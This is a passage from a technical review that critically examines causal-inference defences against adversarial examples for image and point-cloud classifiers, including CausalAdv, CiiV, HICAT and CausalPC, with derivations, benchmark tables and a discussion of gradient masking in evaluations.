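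The joint distribution is P(c) P(s) P(x | c, s) P(y | c) P(e | x, y, θ), and natural and attacked data differ only in the last factor. Under the hard intervention do(E = 0), X̃ = X and the data follow the natural distribution P(X, Y). An attack is a soft intervention that replaces M with the rule

E_adv = argmax_{E′ ∈ B} ℓ(h(X + E′; θ), Y).

Here h is the classifier, ℓ the attacker's objective and B the set of permitted perturbations. Zhang, Gong and colleagues call the result the adversarial distribution, P_θ(X̃, Y). The subscript θ indicates that this distribution changes whenever the classifier does, whereas the shift caused by a new camera or location does not depend on the classifier.

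### Is style the origin of vulnerability?

Because the image is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path S → X ← C → Y and can make style and label dependent. To find where an attack acts, the paper splits the label's distribution by style:

P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(s | X) P(Y | X, s)

It does the same for P_θ(Y | X̃). Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so the attack must work through the other term, the association between label and style given the image. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from the networks' "excessive focus" on this association.

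Two toy examples show when the opened path matters. Let C and S be independent fair bits and let Y = C. In the first example, X = C + S. If X is 0 or 2, it determines the label. If X = 1, then C = 1 − S, so knowing the style would reveal the label, but the classifier receives only X and has to guess. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most 75 per cent.

Now suppose that X = C + 2S. The four possible images are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and C is 1 exactly when X is odd. The image determines the content, so knowing the style adds no information about it. Most benchmark photographs are closer to this case, since people can usually tell what they show. The opened path therefore matters only for images that leave the content ambiguous.

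A classifier can also be vulnerable in the world without ambiguity. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 for inputs between 0.9 and 1.5 or above 2.5, and 0 otherwise, labels all four images correctly, but shifting X = 1 down by 0.2 makes it err. A classifier that rounds its input to the nearest whole number and outputs 1 if the result is odd would withstand any shift smaller than 0.5. The first classifier errs because its boundary at 0.9 is too close to the image at 1, and no association between label and style put the boundary there. The shifted input, 0.8, also never occurs naturally. CausalAdv assumes that natural and perturbed images cover the same set of possible values because perturbations are bounded, but a bound on their size does not guarantee this.

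Other steps of the argument are also weak. In the graph used by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, style is independent of the label, so a predictor that used style alone would do no better than chance. Yet they suggest that a network could do well in training by fitting the association between label and style while dropping the content. As evidence they cite an experiment in which networks trained on wrongly labelled images still classified ordinary images well. But the features those networks learned predict the label, so in this graph the features must carry information about content.

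The split by style is also an application of the law of total probability, which holds for any variable, even irrelevant ones. P_θ(Y | X̃, s) differs from P(Y | X, s) for a simpler reason. The attacker's rule takes the label as an input, so the path Y → E → X̃ adds a new association between the label and the perturbed image, whatever the role of style.

CausalAdv's graph treats style and content as independent, which also excludes the ordinary kind of spurious correlation, the simplest reason for a network to rely on style. *Causal Machine Learning* gives a more general graph in which a hidden confounder links style and content, as habitat links green backgrounds to cows. With such a confounder, style alone predicts the label, even without a collider.

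A well-known artificial dataset of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space is a counterexample to the general claim. As *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes it, each point has norm 1.0 or 1.3 with equal probability, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. In CausalAdv's terms, the radius is the content and the direction is the style. The input determines the radius, so the direction adds no information about the label.

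Yet *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) found that several trained models were vulnerable, with most correctly classified points close to an error. This happened even when the test error was below 1 in 10 million and the search for errors stayed on the spheres, where every perturbed point could also occur naturally. The paper attributes this to high-dimensional geometry, in which even a tiny region of errors can lie close to most of the sphere.

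This failure is not inevitable given the data. A threshold at norm 1.15 would withstand any perturbation smaller than 0.15, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data, where other common methods do not. It is less clear how much the example explains about photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says this geometry is probably not enough to explain practical adversarial examples, and notes that real data may lie closer to a structured manifold than to a uniform sphere.

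A weaker version of CausalAdv's claim still holds. If a perturbation changes the prediction Ŷ but not the content, then Ŷ depends on something other than content. This follows almost directly from the definition of an adversarial perturbation, and it does not show that the network learned the dependence from an association between style S and label Y.

### From the graph to a training objective

The defence tries to make the adversarial distribution resemble the natural one, both overall and for each style:

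min_θ d(P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃)) + λ E_s d(P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s))

Here d measures the distance between two distributions and λ sets the weight of the style term. Neither distribution has a known formula, so the derivation brings in the classifier's own output distribution, Q_θ. If d is the total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives

d(P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃)) ≤ d(P_θ(Y | X̃), Q_θ(Y | X̃)) + d(P(Y | X), Q_θ(Y | X)).

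This step compares the distributions at the same image value, so the method needs natural and perturbed images to cover the same values. Pinsker's inequality then bounds each distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Zhang, Gong and colleagues drop the square root and replace each divergence with the cross-entropy loss CE, the usual loss for classifiers. This replacement is an approximation because the divergence and the loss differ by an entropy term, which is constant for natural data but depends on θ for attacked data.

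Treating the style term in the same way gives the full objective, averaged over the training data:

CE(h(X + E_adv), Y) + γ CE(h(X), Y) + λ [ CE(g(s(X + E_adv)), Y) + β CE(g(s(X)), Y) ]

The function g is an extra classifier that predicts the label from an estimate of the style, s(X), and shares the main classifier's internal features. When γ = λ = 0, only the first term remains, which is standard adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and perturbed images. CausalAdv yields the TRADES objective if λ = 0 and the model's prediction on the clean image replaces the label in the first term. The paper tests CausalAdv-M, which adds the style term to standard adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T, which adds it to TRADES.

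Nobody labels the style of training images, so the method has to estimate it. Let r(X) be the network's last layer of features and W_c the weights that turn them into class scores, so that the estimated content is ĉ = W_c r(X). The estimated style is Gaussian:

ŝ(X) = W_s r(X) + σn,  n ~ N(0, I)

The graph makes style and content independent, so W_s should make ŝ and ĉ independent too. If r(X) is Gaussian with covariance matrix M, this requires

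Cov(ŝ, ĉ) = W_s M W_cᵀ = 0.

When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the condition makes the style directions perpendicular to the classifier's weights. For example, suppose there are two features and the classifier uses only the first, so W_c = (1, 0). Style is then the second feature, W_s = (0, 1). If the two features instead have unit variance and correlation ρ, W_s = (0, 1) leaves a covariance of ρ, and W_s = (−ρ, 1) removes it.

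The Gaussian assumption also avoids having to sample styles. If g is linear with a weight vector w_j for each class j, Jensen's inequality bounds its expected loss:

E[CE] ≤ log Σ_j exp( (w_j − w_y)ᵀμ + (σ²/2) ‖w_j − w_y‖² ),  μ = W_s r(X)

Compared with the ordinary loss at the mean style μ, this loss adds (σ²/2)‖w_j − w_y‖² to the score of each wrong class j, so g must produce a larger margin to offset it.

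This procedure defines style as whatever the current classifier does not use, which could include lighting and texture but also parts of the object that the classifier has not learned to use. The objective trains g to predict the label from these directions. If they contained only style in the graph's sense, g could do no better than chance, because style is independent of the label. If g does learn something, the directions contain information about content. The extra loss then trains the network to keep that information stable under attack, which may well be useful but does not remove a spurious correlation.

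### Gains, costs and what earns them

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. The "best" checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust accuracy, and the "last" is the model at the end of training. The AutoAttack figures are for a larger network, WRN-34-10, and the others are for ResNet-18.

| Training method | Clean images, best | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack |
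|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.56 | 51.92 | 46.38 | 49.58 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 51.82 | 51.56 |
| TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 52.80 | 52.46 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 53.64 | 54.09 |

On ResNet-18, CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points of accuracy under attack and loses 3.1 on clean images. The trade-off is better on the larger network, where CausalAdv-M's best checkpoint loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy and CausalAdv-T loses only 0.1 relative to TRADES. The AutoAttack gains of 2.0 and 1.6 points are the most reliable, because weaker attacks overstate robustness. For example, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered CausalAdv-M's accuracy at the last checkpoint from 51.82 to 48.05 per cent. On CIFAR-100, adding the style term raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.5 points for standard adversarial training and 0.7 for TRADES.

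The improvement is real but modest, and it is harder to tell whether the causal graph explains it. Several of the paper's comparisons suggest that much of it comes from having an extra loss. Adding the TRADES term to CausalAdv-M's objective raises PGD-20 accuracy only from 54.44 to 54.55 per cent, although TRADES alone improves on standard adversarial training by 1.7 points. The TRADES and CausalAdv-M terms therefore seem to have much the same effect, even though TRADES makes no use of style.

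The gain over standard adversarial training is also about twice as large at the last checkpoint (5.4 points) as at the best one. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit late in training, with robust accuracy rising on training images but falling on test images. A loss that limits this overfitting would produce the same pattern whether or not it isolated style.

The main result also departs from the derivation by using a neural network for g, to which the bound for linear classifiers does not apply. PGD-20 accuracy is 53.36 per cent with the linear g and 52.98 per cent when the square roots from Pinsker's inequality are kept. These versions are closer to the theory, but they gain 1.4 and 1.1 points over standard adversarial training, compared with 2.5 for the main result.

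CausalAdv-T's accuracy also depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0.2, it is slightly more accurate than TRADES on both clean images (81.72 per cent) and attacked images (54.06 per cent). At λ = 2, its accuracy drops to 74.42 per cent on clean images and 52.07 per cent on attacked images, both below TRADES.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues sorted test images by how far an attack moved the prediction made from image and style. CausalAdv-M's advantage over standard adversarial training appeared on the images where that prediction moved most. This fits their causal account, but any defence that keeps predictions on clean and attacked images close together might produce the same pattern. A better test would keep the extra loss but apply it to random directions in the feature space instead of the orthogonal ones. The published comparisons vary the form and weight of the loss but not the directions.

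The same doubt came up about deep CAMA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, when the conference meta-review called the causal aspect of their paper "somewhat decorative". In CausalAdv, the graph did lead to a loss that helps, but the results don't show that it helps for the reason based on the graph.

### The Causal Information Bottleneck: style as a confounder

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, also attribute adversarial examples to style but draw a different graph. They make style (S) a common cause of the image (X) and the prediction (Y), X ← S → Y, and add the arrow X → Y. Style is then a confounder, associated with Y even without conditioning on the image. But style can affect a trained network's prediction only through the image, so the direct arrow from S to Y cannot describe a trained classifier.

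Their method starts from the information bottleneck, which trains a network to keep information about the label in its features and discard other information about the image. They add random noise to the features and treat it as an instrumental variable. In a linear model, comparing the outputs for two noise values cancels the contribution of style and leaves the effect of X:

w_xy = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

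The training loss penalises differences between the effects estimated from different noise samples. This encourages the output to respond to small changes in the features at a constant rate, which could improve robustness even if the graph were wrong.

On CIFAR-10 with the older AlexNet network, the causal loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.60 to 28.7 per cent, with almost no change on clean images. Under PGD-20 the method reached 35.89 per cent, far below the 61.20 per cent of adversarial training in the same tests. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a linear causal model cannot accurately represent a highly nonlinear network. The adversarial training figure is well above the 51.92 per cent that ResNet-18 reached in CausalAdv's tests under an attack with the same name and budget, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

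### HICAT: background that helps and background that misleads

Both graphs are based on the assumption that a classifier should not use style. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for one kind of style, the background, in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. They used a segmentation model to remove the backgrounds from 50 images per ImageNet class and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell a lot for some classes but barely changed or rose for others. Background is therefore useful evidence for some classes and misleading for others, as one would expect if a confounder such as habitat links background and content.

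Their defence, HICAT, builds on a form of adversarial training that uses "inverse" adversarial examples. These are images with small changes that make the model more confident in the correct class, and the model learns to give similar outputs on attacked images. Luo and colleagues found that the inverse changes shift the model's attention from the object to the background, so the training target itself can be biased. Their earlier method, DHAT, subtracts the background's contribution in full from every target. HICAT subtracts a share that depends on the image:

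ž* = ž − w(x) ž_B,  w(x) = (1 − b(x)) / 2

Here ž is the vector of class scores for the inverse example, and ž_B is the vector of class scores for its background alone. The bias score b(x) ranges from −1 for a harmful background to 1 for a helpful one. A small network estimates b(x) during training.

The results below are accuracies in per cent. All use the WRN28-10 architecture, with ε = 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

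| Dataset | DHAT, clean | HICAT, clean | DHAT, AutoAttack | HICAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.95 | 85.92 | 53.10 | 54.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.14 | 62.38 | 30.17 | 31.24 |
| ImageNet | 65.90 | 67.12 | 41.70 | 42.85 |

Unlike CausalAdv-M, HICAT improves both clean accuracy and robustness. Luo and colleagues also tested how much the adaptive weight w contributes. With w fixed at one half for every image, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.99 per cent, about the same as DHAT's. Using one weight per class raised this to 53.73 per cent, and using one per image raised it to 54.56 per cent. This is more direct evidence than CausalAdv offers, because the comparison keeps the losses the same and changes only the estimate of how the background acts. More accurate foreground masks from a segmentation model raised the figure to 56.10 per cent but required more computation.

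The bias score itself does not clearly measure what its name suggests. To compute the score that the small network learns to imitate, a separate classifier gives its confidence in the true class for the whole image, p(y | x), and for a copy in which noise replaces the object, p(y | x′). With the difference written as D = p(y | x) − p(y | x′), the definition amounts to

b(x) = D / (|D| + ξ),

where ξ is a constant for numerical stability. If ξ is small, b is close to 1 whenever the object adds confidence and close to −1 whenever it takes confidence away. Take a cow on a beach, and suppose the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.4 for the whole picture, 0.01 for the beach alone and 0.9 for the cow alone. The beach is clearly misleading, but D is 0.39 and the score labels the background helpful.

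Measuring the background's effect requires changing the background and keeping the object, as Luo and colleagues did in their test on ImageNet classes. The score instead changes the object and keeps the background. HICAT's ablations show that adjusting the correction to each image works better than a fixed correction, but they do not show that the adjustment reflects whether the background helps or misleads.

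## CiiV: using image masks as an instrumental variable

CausalAdv and HICAT both have to estimate an image's style or background before correcting for it, and neither estimate clearly measures what it should. An instrumental variable avoids this step because it can remove the influence of an unmeasured confounder. Tang and colleagues used this idea in a defence called CiiV ("causal intervention by instrumental variable"), which hides parts of each image behind random masks and treats the mask as the instrument.

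### How an instrumental variable works

People with more education earn more, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference education causes, because ability and family background affect both and no survey records them fully. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, recall that the economist David Card addressed this problem by using people's proximity to a college. Living near a college makes further study easier but should not raise anyone's pay in other ways. If people who live near colleges earn more, their extra education is the likely reason.

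In the graph, the instrument R is a further cause of the confounded variable X:

R → X → Y,  X ← C → Y

R must be independent of the confounder C and affect Y only through X. Kim and colleagues add that R must change X, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

A linear example shows what the instrument achieves. Let c, r and b be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x := c + r + b,  y := 2x + 3c.

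Raising x by 1 therefore raises y by 2. Ordinary regression gives a different answer, because high values of x tend to come with high values of c:

Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = (2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 3 = 3

The instrument recovers the true effect without any data on c:

Cov(r, y) / Cov(r, x) = 2 / 1 = 2

The method gives a wrong estimate if either condition fails. Adding r directly to the equation for y raises the instrument's estimate to 3. A covariance of ½ between r and c also raises it to 3, since the ratio becomes 4.5 / 1.5. We cannot detect either error from data on r, x and y alone, so justifying an instrument requires knowing how it was generated.

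Tang and colleagues use the same paired comparison as the Causal Information Bottleneck. They divide yᵢ − yⱼ by xᵢ − xⱼ for one item under two values of the instrument, rᵢ and rⱼ, so that c cancels. This version requires the outcome y under both values of r, which economists rarely have, because each person grows up in only one place.

### Masks and the consistency loss

In CiiV's graph, X is the image, Y the prediction, R the mask and C a pattern that tends to accompany a label. Pictures of the digit 1, for example, contain many vertical edges, so a network might count edges instead of recognising the shape. Adding faint edges is easier than redrawing a digit, and Tang and colleagues argue that attackers exploit such patterns.

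The masks imitate the retina, which has many receptors at the centre of gaze and fewer towards the edge. CiiV uses nine centres in a three-by-three grid. For each centre, it keeps a pixel at distance d if

g(d) + ε > 0.9,

where g decreases with distance and ε is a random number between 0 and 1. With the default formula for g, even the farthest pixels of a 32-by-32 image survive more than 70 per cent of the time. Before masking, the method also makes three copies of the image with random changes in intensity and averages them.

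Let α_r be the share of the image that mask r leaves visible. Tang and colleagues assume that the causal part of the output grows in proportion to α_r, while the confounder adds a fixed amount k:

Y(x_r) ≈ α_r Y(do(x)) + k

Their loss compares the outputs under two masks, i and j:

‖αⱼ Y(xᵢ) − αᵢ Y(xⱼ)‖

Under the assumption, the causal parts cancel and the loss equals |αⱼ − αᵢ| ‖k‖. Minimising it pushes k towards zero, but only if the masks cover different amounts. With coverages of 0.9 and 0.8 the loss is 0.1‖k‖, and with equal coverages it is zero whatever the value of k. In practice, CiiV applies the loss to the network's internal features and adds it to the usual classification loss.

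The paper's verbal argument for this loss instead describes confounding patterns as small local details that appear under some masks but not others, so their contribution varies. On that description, the loss is a consistency penalty that discourages features that change with the mask. Such a penalty could well make a network less sensitive to small details, but it does not work by the subtraction in the linear example.

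Tang and colleagues illustrate their theory with an artificial dataset of pictures of triangles, squares and circles scattered with small coloured blocks. Each block in a triangle picture has an 80 per cent chance of being blue, while blocks are more often green in square pictures and red in circle pictures. PGD attacks that fooled an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks and barely changed the shapes, whereas those that fooled a network trained with CiiV altered the shapes.

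This is reasonable evidence that CiiV reduced the network's reliance on colour in that dataset. It is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, because the designers built the spurious feature into the data and the attack could change each pixel by half its full range, far more than the 8/255 allowed in the benchmark tests.

CiiV also does not aim to remove spurious correlations in general. The paper limits C to fragile patterns and excludes meaningful ones, such as a keyboard that usually appears beside a monitor, because an attacker with a small budget can't add or erase a keyboard. A network trained with CiiV could therefore still fail to recognise a monitor on an otherwise empty desk.

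### Is the outcome a prediction or a label?

The causal argument depends on what Y stands for. The objection in the next few paragraphs follows from the paper's definitions and is not a published criticism.

Tang and colleagues define the confounding effect as the difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), and describe an attack as a perturbation δ that widens it for some wrong class y′:

max_δ P(Y = y′ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = y′ | do(X = x + δ))

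The second term must stay the same as for the clean image, because a valid attack does not change what the picture shows. In the paper, Y is the prediction. But a trained network's prediction depends only on its input, so the two terms are equal and the gap is zero for every δ. Keeping the second term the same then keeps the prediction the same, which rules out every successful attack.

Suppose instead that Y is the true label and that the object causes the image. Changing pixels does not change the object, so P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) for every image. On CIFAR-10 this is 10 per cent for each class, so a network that learned this "causal effect" would be useless as a classifier. The instrument leads to the same result. A picture of a frog has the same true label under both masks, so yᵢ − yⱼ = 0 and the estimated effect of the image on the label is zero.

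In a mixed reading, the first term describes the network's output and the second describes the true label. The gap between them then measures the network's error, which an attack does increase. But as with CausalAdv, saying that an attack increases this gap only restates the definition of an adversarial perturbation.

The best reply is that annotators label what they see. The image then causes the label, and a mask could change the label, since a person who saw only a frog's foot might answer differently. Imitating the retina would also make sense, because the network's task would be to reproduce a human judgement.

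This reply gives the instrument an effect to estimate, but CiiV lacks the data to estimate it. The annotators saw whole images, and training reuses their labels for the masked copies, so nobody knows how they would have labeled the copies. The confounder also becomes a problem, because if annotators judge by the image alone, a faint texture can influence the label only through the image and no longer confounds their relationship.

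There could still be confounding between parts of the image, such as the outline of a frog and the texture of the pond. But a mask hides some of both, so if X is the outline, the mask also affects the prediction through the texture. This violates the second condition for an instrument. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that confounding patterns have no stable effect under different masks. That may be true of some patterns, but it depends on the images, and drawing the masks at random does not make it true.

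### Benchmark results

CiiV's usefulness as a defence does not depend on this argument. Tang and colleagues compared it with PGD adversarial training and with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to several copies of an image and combines the predictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The mini-ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels and belong to 100 classes.

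| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | mini-ImageNet, clean | mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.42 | 0.00 | 71.17 | 0.00 |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44 | 40.10 | 52.15 | 6.93 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.94 | 43.18 | 49.79 | 13.52 |
| CiiV | 86.89 | 43.23 | 49.18 | 8.73 |
| CiiV with random augmentation | 89.12 | 47.14 | 51.65 | 18.87 |
| CiiV with PGD adversarial training | 81.35 | 54.21 | 42.85 | 19.30 |

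On CIFAR-10, CiiV matched adversarial training's accuracy under attack and was 3 points more accurate on clean images, without training on adversarial examples. On mini-ImageNet, it did much worse than adversarial training unless Tang and colleagues added random augmentation, a standard set of image distortions.

An ablation on CIFAR-100 separates the effect of the masks from that of the consistency loss. Training on the randomly altered images without the loss gave 18.32 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.05 per cent for the full method and 0 per cent for an undefended network. The loss added about 5 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 points. The random masks and intensity changes accounted for most of the measured robustness, so it matters a great deal whether the attacks dealt properly with that randomness.

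### Gradient masking

PGD and most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow the gradient of the loss. A defence masks its gradients if they do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. These attacks then fail even though such examples exist, and the defence looks more robust than it is.

Randomness can have this effect. If the network draws a new mask at every pass, each gradient belongs to one mask, and a step that raises the loss under that mask may do nothing under the next. An attacker should instead maximise the average loss over masks:

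max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} E_r [ L(f(x + δ, r), y) ]

The attacker computes many gradients with different random draws and averages them before each step, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Suppose that the average gradient for one pixel is 1, but the masks add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient has the right sign only 58 per cent of the time. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is then right 98 per cent of the time.

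A later defence shows how much this can matter. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with the same ε of 8/255. They strengthened the attack in stages:

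| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Examples made on a version that averages the layers' scores | 32.6 |
| Averaging gradients over the randomness as well | 27.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 |

Using the better of this attack and a second one for each image gave 10.9 per cent. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. The figures above come from their corrected version.

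This history shows that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of a randomised defence. It does not show that CiiV would lose as much robustness, because the largest single drop came from replacing that defence's unusual rule for combining layers, and CiiV has no such rule.

### How thoroughly did CiiV's evaluation test it?

Tang and colleagues ran a published checklist of tests for gradient masking. PGD was stronger than the single-step FGSM, as it should be. Accuracy under PGD fell to zero when the perturbation budget was large enough, and it stopped falling after about 100 steps with the usual budget. They also tried targeted and gradient-free attacks.

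The tests without gradients were too weak to show whether CiiV is robust. One of them, SPSA, estimates the gradient from changes in the output. With a doubled budget of 16/255, it left CiiV at 86.75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost its clean accuracy. But it also left the undefended network at 68.60 per cent, even though PGD defeats that network almost completely with half the budget.

The paper describes no attack that averages gradients over the random masks and intensity changes. This omission is more serious because CiiV's accuracy under attack fell as its input became less random. CiiV normally averages three randomly altered copies of each image, and using more copies reduces the randomness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.25 per cent with one copy, 43.23 per cent with three and 37.87 per cent with five. Tang and colleagues say that less averaging suppresses more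 of the confounding patterns. The same trend would appear if the randomness were merely interfering with the attack. An attack with averaged gradients could tell the two explanations apart.

When the perturbation's total length (its ℓ₂ norm) was limited to 0.5, AutoAttack reduced CiiV's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 4 points, from 86.89 to 82.48 per cent, and reduced the accuracy of PGD adversarial training by 28 points. CiiV may be much better against this attack, but gradient masking would also produce such a large advantage for a method that trains on no adversarial examples.

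Tang and colleagues cite the appearance of the perturbations as further evidence, because an attack on CiiV has to erase visible structures. Attacks on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" also produced interpretable perturbations, with recognisable features of the target class, yet that defence had little robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that neither interpretable perturbations nor analogies with human vision, both of which Tang and colleagues rely on, are reliable signs of robustness.

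No one appears to have independently re-tested CiiV, so its 43.23 per cent is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy under attack. The true figure could be close to that or far lower.

### Adversarial instrumental variable regression

Kim and colleagues apply instrumental variables inside the network. Their instrument is the shift that an attack causes in the network's features:

Z = F_adv − F_natural

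F_adv and F_natural are the features of the attacked and the clean image. One small network is trained to find "causal features", which still lead to the correct label, while a second is trained to find feature shifts that make the causal features as hard as possible to find. The defence then adds a loss that pulls the features of attacked images towards the causal ones.

An attack is a strange choice of instrument, because the attacker chooses the perturbation using the image and its label. College proximity is a useful instrument because nobody sets it according to a person's ability. Kim and colleagues test whether Z affects the outcome only through the attacked features by feeding Z alone to the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0 per cent, and they conclude that Z by itself does not help prediction. But random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 per cent of the time. A network that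 is never right is getting information about the true label from Z, so the instrument is not independent of the label.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the added loss raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack from 43.0 to 46.2 per cent, and clean accuracy from 82.0 to 82.6 per cent. When Kim and colleagues added it to four stronger defences, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

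### Adversarial double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment when many measured characteristics influence both treatment and outcome. For example, to estimate how a drug's dose affects blood pressure, an analyst predicts each patient's dose and blood pressure from their medical history. The analyst then checks whether patients who received more than the predicted dose had higher or lower blood pressure than predicted. To limit bias from overfitting, the analyst fits the predictions on one part of the data and estimates the effect on another.

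In Lee, Kim and Ro (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, the treatment is the perturbation t and the outcome is the network's prediction. Here, though, the experimenter can set the perturbation at will and compute its effect on the output directly, so there is no hidden confounding to remove. After several approximations, the derivation arrives at a reweighted form of adversarial training:

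τ · CE(f(x + t), y) + CE(f(x), y),  τ = 1/p − 1

CE is the cross-entropy loss and p is the network's confidence in the wrong class. The method applies this loss only to images that the attack has pushed into a wrong class, and adds it to an ordinary adversarial training loss on the other half of each batch. τ is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.33 when p is 0.3, so training concentrates on errors made with low confidence.

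For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.5 to 55.6 per cent and clean accuracy from 83.1 to 84.5 per cent. The gain under AutoAttack depended on restricting the loss to successful attacks, and when Lee and colleagues included unsuccessful ones, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 49.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy under attack by 2.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by the same amount.

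The starting figure of 49.5 per cent, from standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18, also affects how to read the other results. Under the same attack and budget, Tang and colleagues report 43.18 per cent for this method and Kim and colleagues report 43.0 per cent. Differences in the training recipe, such as when to stop, can evidently change the result by 6 points. Against the stronger baseline, CiiV would no longer match adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the 46.2 per cent that Kim and colleagues reached would fall below it.

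### CausalPC

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CausalPC*, defend classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points in space such as those a laser scanner records. They do not use an instrument but another way of handling a hidden confounder U, front-door adjustment. It requires a variable Z that carries the whole effect of X on Y, here the object's basic structure:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

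CausalPC replaces P(x′) with the distribution of point clouds that scans of the same object could produce. It obtains Z by picking points that lie far apart, simulates new scans by filling in extra points and sampling from them at random, and averages the predictions.

In this graph, U stands for sensor noise and adversarial perturbations, which affect the point cloud, and for annotation errors, which affect the answer. U appears as a confounder only because Huang and colleagues combine these "for convenience", but two separate kinds of noise under one name are not a common cause. The imitated scans also start from the attacked point cloud, so they can still contain the perturbation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the causal framework and the algorithm.

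On ModelNet40, a dataset of objects in 40 categories, CausalPC raised the DGCNN classifier's accuracy from 29.2 to 72.0 per cent, averaged over four attacks. The best competing defence reached 42.4 per cent. CausalPC's advantage was much smaller with PointCNN, another classifier, where it reached 66.6 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for removing outlying points. Like CiiV, CausalPC samples randomly when it classifies, and the main paper describes no attack that averages over this randomness.

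## Adversarial training and reliance on spurious features

CausalAdv traces adversarial vulnerability to an association between label and style, and CiiV traces it to faint patterns that accompany a label. If attacks exploit spurious features, adversarial training should make a model rely on them less. But tests on image classifiers have mostly found that it makes them rely more on one common spurious feature, the background. This is probably because adversarial training discourages the use of features that are easy to alter, and a background can be spurious but hard to alter.

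### Useful features that are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work because classifiers use real patterns in the data that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

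E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ(x):

E[ min_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because a feature's usefulness alone determines whether it lowers the loss.

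Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. For each training image, they chose a wrong class t, added a small perturbation that made a standard network output t, and relabelled the image as t. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because an image that still looks like a dog may be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

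| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed and relabelled, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed and relabelled, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

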